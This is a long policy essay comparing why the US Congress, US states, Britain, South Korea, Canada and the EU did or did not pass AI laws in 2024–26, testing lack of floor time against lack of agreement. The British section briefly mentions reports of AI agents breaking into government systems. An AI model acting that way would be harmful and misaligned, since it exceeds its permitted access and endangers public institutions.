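In early September 2026, Washington's debate over AI focused mostly on data centers and their electricity use. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) describes how that changed over one weekend. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay proposing that companies slow down. The four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing their models' development, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called for "decisive action now."

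The congressional calendar left little time for legislation. The Senate returned from a five-week break on a Monday, and the House planned to leave at the end of that week until early November because of the midterm elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

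Johnson and Trump opposed new regulation on its merits. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson argued that companies could slow down on their own, and that a moratorium on development would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. He also pointed out that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be.

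Senate leaders were more open to a law but sounded doubtful about passing one soon. Thune, now the majority leader, said that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him. Asked about the new bill he was preparing with Klobuchar, he said he would have to see whether it got any traction "with everything going on right now." His deputy, John Barrasso, mentioned the tight schedule and other legislative priorities. These remarks, reported in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), are the best direct evidence that lack of time is holding up AI laws. But Barrasso also said that he did not see a solution ready for a vote, which is a complaint about lack of agreement.

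Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday, and several said afterwards that the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth. The lunch was an opportunity for the majority to take up the subject, so attention may not have been the only thing missing. Senators may have had too much else to cover, or they may have preferred to avoid a subject on which their party's president had just taken a hard line.

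There was no shortage of proposals. The table lists the main ones that members were promoting that month.

| Sponsors | Main provisions | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House, both parties) | Large developers publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk; no state laws on AI development for three years | Some Democrats and safety advocates opposed the preemption |
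| Thune and Klobuchar (Senate, both parties) | Frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks under federal oversight | Text not yet public in the middle of the month |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate, both parties) | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | No vote scheduled |
| Kennedy (Senate, Republican) | Companies build a "kill switch" into advanced models and control it | Blocked on September 16 |
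| Lieu and Moran (House, both parties) | Kill switch, plus power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns | Seeking support |
| Warner and Schatz (Senate, Democrats) | Federal board sets enforceable standards and sees new models 45 days before release | Blocked on September 29 |
| Sanders and Casar (both chambers, progressive) | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | No vote scheduled |

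None of these was a finished bill that had enough votes and lacked only floor time. Roll Call judged that no measure had a critical mass of support. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) thought consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year" and expected Trump to veto anything ambitious. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found members "all over the map" even within their own parties. Two of the bills required a kill switch but differed on whether the government could order a company to use it.

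The Obernolte and Trahan bill was the most developed attempt at a trade between the parties. It offered Republicans a temporary ban on state laws about AI development and Democrats a federal safety duty. Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, so the House Democratic leadership was not hostile. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption under a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing. The bill required developers to publish frameworks, which is a lighter duty than outside testing. The two sides were still arguing over how much safety regulation Democrats should get in exchange for a ban on state laws.

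### Two requests, two objections

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to bypass the calendar on September 16 by asking for unanimous consent to advance the kill-switch bill, which would have taken a few minutes. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a system for analyzing prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, and Kennedy refused, saying more study would mean more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

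Paul objected to the bill's substance, but he was only one senator. If 60 others supported the bill, the obstacle was the floor time needed to overcome a single opponent. The Senate held no vote that would show whether they did. Kennedy did not sound as if he had 60 votes. Before making the request, he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill was certainly impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session.

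Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar request on September 29 for a more demanding bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and required developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill was so new that it had no number yet. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what happened next.

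Cruz objected, partly for reasons that more time alone would not resolve. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for independent judges, and insisted that a federal standard also address state laws. He also said Congress should not legislate hastily or through a closed process, an objection that is partly about time, since a few months of hearings and markups would weaken it.

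Warner and Cruz may both have been right about their colleagues. A senator can believe that Congress must act on AI and still vote against every bill on offer. Surveys and speeches that show wide support for "doing something" are therefore poor evidence that a bill would pass if it got floor time. Passage depends on how many members would accept the same text.

On the day of Warner's request, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and signed a set of voluntary commitments with them. Johnson told CNBC that morning that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to *'I hope it's voluntary'* (Stan, 2026). He promised further deliberation but no legislation. Republican Senator Josh Hawley called in the *Washington Post* for mandatory testing of models before deployment, while his Republican colleague Thom Tillis wanted industry to write the first set of rules and Congress to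 codify some of them later.

### Would more days have helped?

The Senate was short of time before the election. It had at most fifteen weekdays between its return on September 14 and its departure around the start of October, and it faced a funding deadline on September 30. By the Congressional Research Service's timetable, one contested bill could have used eleven of those days. Even a frontier AI bill with 60 firm supporters would have had only a slim chance of passing that month unless its opponents gave up early. But lack of agreement had already kept any such bill from getting that much support.

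More time in session won't produce AI laws if something else is also enough to block them. Jay Obernolte seemed to see the problem this way. Asked about keeping the House in session, he told Kight and colleagues that he did not know that "staying in more weeks in September is going to be the catalyst." He had an AI bill of his own that could have used those weeks, which makes his doubt more credible. But the remark was also convenient for him, because he belonged to a majority whose leaders showed no sign of wanting to stay.

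Johnson said on television that he would recall the House and schedule a vote "if we had the solution." That committed him to fairly little, because as Speaker he would decide what counted as a solution. The House clearly had time, since it was about to spend some seven weeks away from Washington and can pass a bill under a special rule in an afternoon. Members lacked attention for legislation because they wanted to spend October campaigning. If Congress had met during those weeks, it might have made more progress in negotiations, though probably not enough to produce a law over Trump's opposition.

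The months before September further weaken the argument that Congress lacked time. The Senate cut its hours sharply in the first seven months of 2026 and then took five weeks off. If Thune had a bill that 60 senators would support, the Senate had time for it. But in September, twenty months into the Congress, he and Klobuchar were still preparing to reintroduce their bill, although an earlier version had cleared committee two years before. Reintroducing an old text takes minutes, so they must have wanted to change it or been waiting for a better moment.

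This is also the hardest episode to attribute to one cause. Thune knows AI policy well and used to chair the Commerce Committee, but he also has more demands on his attention than anyone else in the Senate. A less busy sponsor might have settled the text in 2025, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the delay came from Thune's schedule, the argument over preemption or reluctance to cross the president.

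Leaders did find time for an AI measure they favored. On September 15, amid the alarm about frontier models, the House was due to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop communities from paying more for electricity because of data centers. Thune left open the possibility of a Senate vote on a version of it. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Republicans wanted to show voters that data centers would not raise their bills.

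That contrast fits Schiff's finding that the public draws members of Congress to AI through its economic effects. Voters see an electricity bill every month, but they have only read about losing control of an AI system. This is one example, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a counterexample, since concern about sexual abuse was enough to pass it. A better generalization may be that both measures addressed a harm that voters could easily picture and few members were willing to defend.

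### Chip controls in the defense bill

Export controls on AI chips are the best comparison for the safety bills, because Congress took them up in the same months and they faced serious opposition. Senate Democrats were pressing Trump on the controls when he met Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its defense authorization bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

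On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the final version. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the government still lets companies sell to China case by case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and Scott's was the last approval they needed. The leaders expected to release the full text within days, and the provisions could still change or be dropped.

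If these bills survive, floor time will explain one part of the result and agreement among leaders another. Debating three disputed bills one after another could take the Senate as many as 33 session days, which no majority leader would allow, so the sponsors needed the defense bill and had to wait for December. Their bills got a place in it because a small number of leaders and committee chairs agreed to them, and the lack of such agreement explains why no frontier safety bill had become law. A safety bill with the same approvals could have gone into the defense bill too, at least if it had a plausible link to national security.

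Restricting sales to a rival probably helped chip controls. Johnson, Cruz and Trump all used competition with China as an argument against regulating American developers. Members can use the same argument for chip controls, so Republicans can vote for them without abandoning it. The controls also leave state laws alone, so they avoid the dispute over preemption.

### How often important issues fail

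Congress fails to legislate on most prominent issues, so its failure on AI needs less special explanation than it seems to. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University and the Brookings Institution, developed the standard measure of this gridlock. For each Congress since 1947, she lists the issues that the *New York Times* discussed in its unsigned editorials, treats those with more editorials as more salient, and calculates the share on which Congress had not enacted a law before it ended. That share has risen over the decades for the most salient issues, reaching about three-quarters in the Congress of 2011–12.

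If that rate still holds, each Congress has a 75 percent chance of failing to pass a major law on a given prominent issue. AI has been prominent for about two Congresses, since the release of ChatGPT. If the two results are independent, the chance that both Congresses fail is 56 percent. The chance is higher if an issue that fails once is more likely to fail again, which seems probable. So an observer who knew only that AI had become important in late 2022 should have expected no major law by the end of 2026.

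The comparison depends on what counts as one issue. AI regulation looks like a failure when treated as a single issue, but the record in this Congress looks close to normal when the subject is split into five. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers faked intimate images. It rejected a moratorium on state laws without putting anything in its place, and it passed nothing on the safety of frontier models. In early December, chip export provisions were on their way into the defense bill, and action on electricity costs had support from Republican leaders in both chambers. That is one success in five so far, or two if the chip provisions become law, compared with the one in four that Binder's figure implies. The choice of five parts is arbitrary, but any reasonable division would count the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a success.

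Binder's measure doesn't separate the two explanations, because it counts an issue that ran out of time the same as one that never had the votes. But she explains the differences between Congresses mainly in terms of agreement. She finds more gridlock when different parties control Congress and the presidency, when the parties are further apart, and when the House and Senate disagree. The first condition did not apply in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House, but they still disagreed about AI. Hawley asked for mandatory tests, Paul objected to a kill switch, Blackburn defended state laws, and the president thought the whole subject was a hoax.

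## How have AI bills fared in legislatures that set their agendas differently?

If a crowded calendar is the main thing keeping Congress from passing AI rules, AI bills should do better in legislatures with less crowded calendars, or where a majority government can give its own bills as much floor time as it likes. A rough comparison is possible because US state legislatures meet for anywhere from a few weeks to most of the year, and ministers largely control the timetable in some national parliaments.

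### Fifty legislatures at once

State lawmakers introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, then introduced 1,208 in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the legislative tracker MultiState.ai. The share that passed fell from 16 percent to 12 percent. A limit on attention would produce that pattern, since a legislature can't debate twice as many AI bills just because its members file them, but so would a rise in weak or contentious bills.

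The states look more prolific than they are because there are fifty of them. The average state passed about three AI laws in 2025. Congress passed 25 in the decade to 2025, or two and a half a year, by Stanford HAI's count. The comparison is loose because the two counts use different definitions and the federal figure is a ten-year average, but it doesn't suggest that a typical state legislature has far more room on its agenda for AI than Congress does.

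The laws also resemble the federal ones in content. MultiState.ai sorts the 144 by what they require.

| Kind of state AI law, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Prohibits or penalizes particular uses of AI, chiefly deepfakes | 67 |
| Puts duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 |
| Imposes no duties (study groups, permission to test self-driving cars) | 27 |
| Puts duties only on public bodies | 22 |

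Most of the 28 laws that bind private companies are narrow, often covering a single profession. The two exceptions are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of frontier models to write and share safety reports, much as several of the stalled federal bills would. California's legislature had already found time to pass a tougher bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, after the text had changed.

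### Why the trackers disagree

Other counts of the same laws differ considerably. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) report 131 state AI laws for 2024 in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a third more than MultiState.ai's 99. Counts of bills differ even more. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, tried to collect every AI-related bill in the fifty states and found 385. They give the period as the 2025 sessions in one place and as January 2023 to October 2025 in another, but either way their total is less than a third of MultiState.ai's figure for 2025 alone.

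Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as an AI law. A tracker that left out the 67 laws on deepfakes and similar misuse would report 77 for 2025, and one that counted only duties on private companies would report 28. Counts also depend on when the tally closed. New York finished its safety law in December, after many year-end tallies had closed, and MultiState.ai had to revise its November figures. That law has different numbers in the New York Assembly and Senate, so a careless tracker could count it twice. Trackers may also disagree on whether to count a budget act with one clause on AI. Changes over time within one tracker are therefore more informative than comparisons between trackers.

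### Which states act

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 2018 to 2022, when state legislators introduced 181 AI bills and enacted 27. It estimates each state's odds of enacting an AI law in a given year from the state's economy, party control, voters and legislature. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with roughly 60 to 65 percent lower odds. Each additional point of inflation was associated with 73 to 92 percent lower odds, depending on the model.

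Parinandi and colleagues attribute this to lawmakers' worry about optics, though it looks like economic trouble crowding a new subject off the agenda. They think voters who fear for their jobs may see AI as a job destroyer and resent a legislature that seems busy with it. Inflation may also make businesses less willing to accept new rules.

As a check, they ran a similar analysis on the introduction of AI bills, which uses no floor time, and also found fewer introductions when unemployment was high. The odds of introduction fell by about a third for each additional point of unemployment. A shortage of floor time can't explain that drop, but a shortage of members' attention could. The estimated effect on enactment is larger, as expected if a crowded floor is a further obstacle, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two effects differ.

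The economic results are also less reliable than they look. The inflation variable is the national rate, so it takes only about half a dozen values in the dataset, and anything else peculiar to the high-inflation years would show up as an inflation effect. Unemployment varies between states, but it peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short and filled the rest with emergency business. The models include a steady time trend but no separate term for 2020. Some of the unemployment effect may therefore be a pandemic effect, which would make it a fairly pure case of crowding out after all.

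The study comes close to testing capacity directly with legislative professionalism, an index that combines members' pay, their staff and the time they spend in session. The index had no significant association with AI laws or AI bills. But the study included only 27 laws, and its main estimate, 3.45 with a standard error of 4.53, is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

The results on party control point more toward agreement. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were no more likely to introduce AI bills but were more likely to enact AI laws, though the latter result is only marginally significant. Parinandi and colleagues also tried to include a variable for whether one party held both chambers, but dropped it because it predicted adoption perfectly. That presumably means no state with a split legislature enacted an AI law, but few states had split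 legislatures in those years. Votes on AI bills also became more partisan. By the last year of the data, they divided the parties more than the average vote did, though this is based on only 32 roll calls.

Denford and colleagues used a different method, qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to occur with an outcome. Two combinations went with many AI bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Three went with few: a Republican-leaning electorate, an older population with low income, and an older population with a Republican governor. They conclude that some states lack the money and institutions to act, while others can act but don't want to.

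That division is useful because it resembles the one between lack of time and lack of agreement. But the study measures capacity by wealth, and a rich state can have a crowded legislature. It also counts bills introduced, not laws enacted. The method gives no margin of error, and with only fifty states and several overlapping conditions (Democratic states tend to be richer), it can't show which condition is responsible.

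### Short sessions

The number of laws and other major actions on AI in each state makes the ideological barrier look lower. Since states began acting on AI, MultiState.ai counts 38 major actions in California, 16 in Texas, 15 each in Illinois and New York, and 14 in Utah. Republicans run Texas and Utah, and both states have short regular sessions, at 140 days every two years in Texas and 45 days a year in Utah. If days in session were the binding limit, neither state should rank near the top.

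The totals include governors' orders and agency rules, which need no floor time, and they count a task force the same as a safety law. Short sessions may also affect what passes more than how much. By the time the Texas AI act of 2025 passed, many of the duties it had originally placed on private companies applied only to public bodies. A sponsor with a few weeks left has good reason to drop provisions that are holding up votes. But companies had objected to those duties on the merits, and they would presumably have done so in a longer session too.

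Virginia's legislature went further in less time, passing a broad bill on high-risk AI systems in a session of about six weeks in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, so lack of time did not stop the bill. However, these few states were chosen for being active. A better test would compare bills of similar ambition in long and short sessions, allowing for party control and state wealth.

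### Colorado gets extra days

Colorado comes closer to an experiment, because its legislature got extra time to work on an AI law it could not settle. In May 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. The law required developers and users of systems that make important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

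Colorado's constitution limits regular sessions to 120 days. In the 2025 session, the sponsor's attempt to revise the state's AI law collapsed in the final days, possibly because of the deadline. Governor Polis called a special session that August, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on its short agenda. Legislators, technology companies and consumer groups tried again to agree on how to divide liability between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. The talks failed within days, and the legislature instead delayed the law's start date to June 30, 2026.

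The special session had only two main subjects, which is about as uncrowded as a legislature's agenda gets, yet it produced no revision. The session was short, and the budget took much of the leaders' effort. But the talks had already been going on for more than a year, so another week is unlikely to have been enough.

Gaikwad and colleagues note that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026. It did so at the end of another 120-day session, weeks before the postponed law was due to take effect. If legislators had done nothing, a law that the governor and much of the industry disliked would have bound companies, so the subject had become compulsory in Adler and Wilkerson's sense. That probably did more to bring about the replacement than the number of days available.

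### Thirty-seven bills and none on AI

House of Commons rules give government business precedence on most days, so a British government with a majority doesn't have to find floor time for its bills. Labour won a majority of more than 150 seats in July 2024. Departments compete earlier, for a place in the King's Speech, which lists the bills the government plans for a session.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The King's Speech that July sounded more tentative, saying that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation." In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI complains that neither a draft expected at the end of 2024 nor a consultation the government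 had announced for the following autumn ever appeared. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of a bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, listed 37 bills. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that none of them would regulate frontier AI.

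Lack of time is a poor explanation for this record. The session that began in July 2024 lasted nearly two years, about twice the usual length, and the government made time for AI legislation when it wanted to. One of the 37 bills would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, and another would let regulators relax rules so that companies can test new products. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law two weeks before the speech, makes it a crime to create or supply AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. It also gives ministers powers to regulate AI services that help people commit certain online offenses. Like similar measures in Congress, these provisions were part of a larger bill and addressed harms that almost nobody defends.

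Copyright explains more. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers were furious. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a bill on data use to make AI companies disclose the works they had used, and the Commons removed the amendment each time. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, afterwards planned a larger AI bill for the next session that would also cover copyright.

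That plan made the AI bill depend on settling copyright policy, which the government couldn't do. By the spring of 2026, Osborne Clarke reports, the government "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright and would not change the law until it was confident that reform would meet its aims. Ministers could have introduced a short bill on frontier models alone, but the Lords could still have attached copyright amendments to it, because a government's control of the timetable doesn't extend to what peers propose. British press reports in early 2025 also attributed the delay partly to reluctance to annoy the new Trump administration. A narrow frontier bill would not have avoided that problem, since American companies build most frontier models.

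### Attention without a bill

The British case became more informative in the autumn of 2026, when AI was no longer a neglected subject. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and reports of AI agents breaking into government systems had increased the pressure for a law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports Narayan's argument that the country lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A technology lawyer replied that Narayan was overstating the legal position, because infringement usually leads to a civil lawsuit, not a ban.

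Narayan (2026) had sounded more open in a letter of September 23, telling Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

The government did have a suitable bill to amend, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water companies. It had survived the end of the previous session because the British Parliament can carry a bill over into the next one. As early as May, an MP asked about changing it to deal with frontier AI, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. In July, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). On October 12, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill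 against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for instance by having operators report near misses.

The government tabled a new clause soon afterwards. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A clause in a bill already before the Lords needs very little extra time, so a government that wanted binding rules quickly could have built on this one.

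Ministers instead argued against a dedicated law. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI developers should be transparent, report incidents quickly and accept independent checks, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2026). He quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. But when MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that he hopes for an agreement among the G20 countries in November 2027 and has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. According to the same article, the government has no timetable for a bill.

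Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further, saying the government could not simply pass a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed making testing before release a legal duty because companies might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain. Officials also fear losing the AI Security Institute's early access to American models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*.

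Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on company goodwill. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models, or any action when its assessment differs from a company's. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop a deployment. The disagreement over whether a law would secure access or end it is about how AI companies would behave, and more debating time wouldn't settle it.

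Britain is the clearest case of a government that paid attention to AI but still did not introduce a bill. Its prime minister has chaired a cabinet committee on the subject. At different times, ministers gave copyright, existing law, international agreement and access to models as reasons for having no bill, and none of these is a lack of parliamentary time. Their explanations aren't conclusive, since a government that controls the timetable can hardly blame a lack of time.

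### Political crises in Seoul and Ottawa

In the winter of 2024–25, political crises hit two countries whose parliaments were considering AI bills, and one bill became law while the other died.

South Korea passed its AI law during a worse crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and soldiers entered the National Assembly building. Legislators voted down the decree within hours and impeached Yoon on December 14. On December 26, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously. It also voted that day on new judges for the Constitutional Court, which would decide whether Yoon stayed in office, and the next day it impeached the acting president.

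The Assembly had an unusually strong reason to ignore AI, so the vote is good evidence against simple crowding out, the idea that a big enough crisis stops everything else. The bill survived because most of the work on it was done before the crisis. An earlier version cleared a subcommittee in February 2023, but civil society groups objected that it favored industry, and it expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. In the new Assembly, members merged 19 bills into one, and the responsible committee approved the result on November 26, a week before martial law. Both main parties supported it, and only a review by the Assembly's legislation committee and a quick vote remained.

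The act was also fairly easy to support. It combines help for the AI industry with duties such as labeling AI-generated content and managing the risks of "high-impact" systems, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A law with large penalties might not have been ready by November, and the crisis could then have delayed it considerably.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the last part of a bill that also rewrote the country's privacy law. The bill waited ten months for the House of Commons to approve it in principle, then until the autumn for committee hearings. Critics said the AI part left nearly everything important to later regulations, and the minister responsible offered extensive amendments. When the committee began voting on the bill clause by clause in 2024, it started with the privacy part and never moved on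 to the AI part. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and kills unfinished bills. An election followed before Parliament could return to them.

Combining two subjects in one bill can save floor time, but a committee still works through the text clause by clause. In this bill, a long argument about privacy delayed the AI rules, so one part of the bill crowded out another. A dispute over government documents also blocked the floor for much of the autumn of 2024, but the AI bill was in committee and did not need floor time then.

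It is less clear that prorogation explains the failure of Canada's AI bill. The Liberals, who had written the bill, won the April 2025 election and had a new Parliament in which to pass it. That June, Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and he did not plan to bring the bill back in its old form. If lack of time had been the only problem, the obvious choice would have been to reintroduce the same text.

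The two cases suggest that a crisis does the most damage to a bill that still needs negotiation. Legislators already agreed on the Korean bill, so it needed only a few minutes of their time, while the Canadian bill needed months of work from people who still disagreed.

### One proposer in Brussels

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the sole right to propose most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend the Commission's text and must agree on a common version. Members of Parliament can't file hundreds of competing AI bills, so the attention a subject gets goes to a single text. The EU had no equivalent of Washington's rival proposals of September 2026.

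Giving one body the sole power to propose laws doesn't guarantee speed. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first hundred days as Commission president, which began in December 2019, but the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. Parliament then spent most of the year deciding which committees should lead before choosing two to do so jointly. Members filed more than 3,000 amendments. The Council reached its position in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament adopted its position the following June, adding duties for the developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on those models until shortly before negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, a little over three years after the proposal.

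The AI Act kept moving through a pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and an energy crisis, probably because most of the work took place in committees and closed negotiations that could run alongside everything else. The longest delays came from disputes over who would lead and what the act should cover. The European election in June 2024 also helped, because negotiators wanted to finish before it.

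The EU took about 32 months to get its AI bill from proposal to political agreement, and Canada's bill had nearly 31 months before it died. Elapsed time is only a crude measure of attention, but the Canadian government can't easily claim that its bill had no chance to pass.

EU lawmakers then reopened parts of the AI Act that had not yet begun to apply. Its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026, less than six months later. According to Osborne Clarke, the agreement fixes a new timeline for the high-risk rules, shortens a grace period for labeling AI-generated content,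 and bans AI systems that create intimate images without consent. The hardest dispute concerned AI built into products that other EU laws already cover, such as machinery, elevators and toys. The agreement still needed formal adoption, which negotiators intended to complete before August 2.

Negotiating the delay took less than a fifth of the time spent negotiating the original act. It was a smaller job, and everyone involved knew when the original rules would otherwise take effect. Colorado's legislature had faced a similar deadline. In both places, the law's supporters won legislators' attention once and passed a broad act, then had to return to it because those required to obey or enforce it weren't ready. A bill passed in a burst of attention can therefore leave a legislature with more work on AI in later years.

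### Counting the cases

The table sorts the main episodes by whether time or agreement was missing. The entries are judgments, and some are closer than others.

| Episode | Was time short? | Was there agreement on a text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, special session, 2025 | Somewhat | No | Postponed |
| UK, 2024–26 | No | No | No AI bill |
| Canada, 2022–25 | Yes, at the end | No | Bill died |
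| South Korea, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Law |
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | No | Yes, after long disputes | Law |
| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025–26 | Yes, because of the August date | Yes | Provisional deal |

In each episode, the result matched whether there was agreement. Available time was a less reliable guide, since South Korea passed its law and the EU reached its provisional deal when time was short, while Britain had time and produced no bill. The crowding explanation predicts that some bills with an agreed text will fail because the legislature is too busy, but none of these episodes includes such a failure. South Korea had an agreed text and a busy legislature, and its bill passed.

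Six episodes are weak evidence, and these six are not independent. Two concern the EU's AI Act, which also influenced legislators in Colorado, Canada and South Korea. All six are also well known because someone had introduced or promised a bill. Crowding out might mainly affect proposals that no minister or committee chair ever had time to take up, and those leave almost no record to compare.

Reaching agreement also takes attention. South Korean legislators merged 19 bills before the crisis. If martial law had come in September instead of December, the table might have a "no" under agreement, and an explanation based on time would look much better. Canada's entry might also have been different if the committee had taken up the AI clauses first, because it might have found a compromise. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that a busy calendar rarely stops a finished bill from passing.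 It is much weaker evidence of how many AI bills go unfinished because the people who could finish them are working on something else.

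## Can legislators save time by handing AI rules to agencies?

If too few legislators have time to finish AI rules, they could delegate the work by passing a statute that lets an agency or minister make binding rules. The legislature spends its time once, on the statute, and officials then write as many rules as the subject needs. US federal regulation began this way. Caputo recounts that judges and legislatures in the late nineteenth century could not handle disputes over railroad rates quickly or expertly enough, so expert commissions took over the disputes. Congress created the first modern federal commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887.

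Handing rules to agencies saves time because dozens of agency offices can write them at once without waiting for a slot on the floor. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 places where the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, called for a rule. If the Senate had debated each one as a contested bill, at 60 hours apiece, the work would have filled its schedule for more than eighteen years at the 2025 pace. Agencies finished about 70 percent of the rules in six years. Congress could not have matched that, but six years is a long time in AI, and nearly a third of the rules were still unfinished.

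### Make or buy

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing detailed rules uses up committee time, invites members to trade favors, and risks mistakes on subjects few members understand. Leaving the details to an agency avoids those problems, but the agency may follow the president's wishes instead of Congress's, and somebody has to monitor it. Epstein and O'Halloran call all of these transaction costs, a broader use of the term than Jones and Baumgartner's. They expect Congress to delegate a decision whenever the political drawbacks of delegating are smaller than those of making the decision itself.

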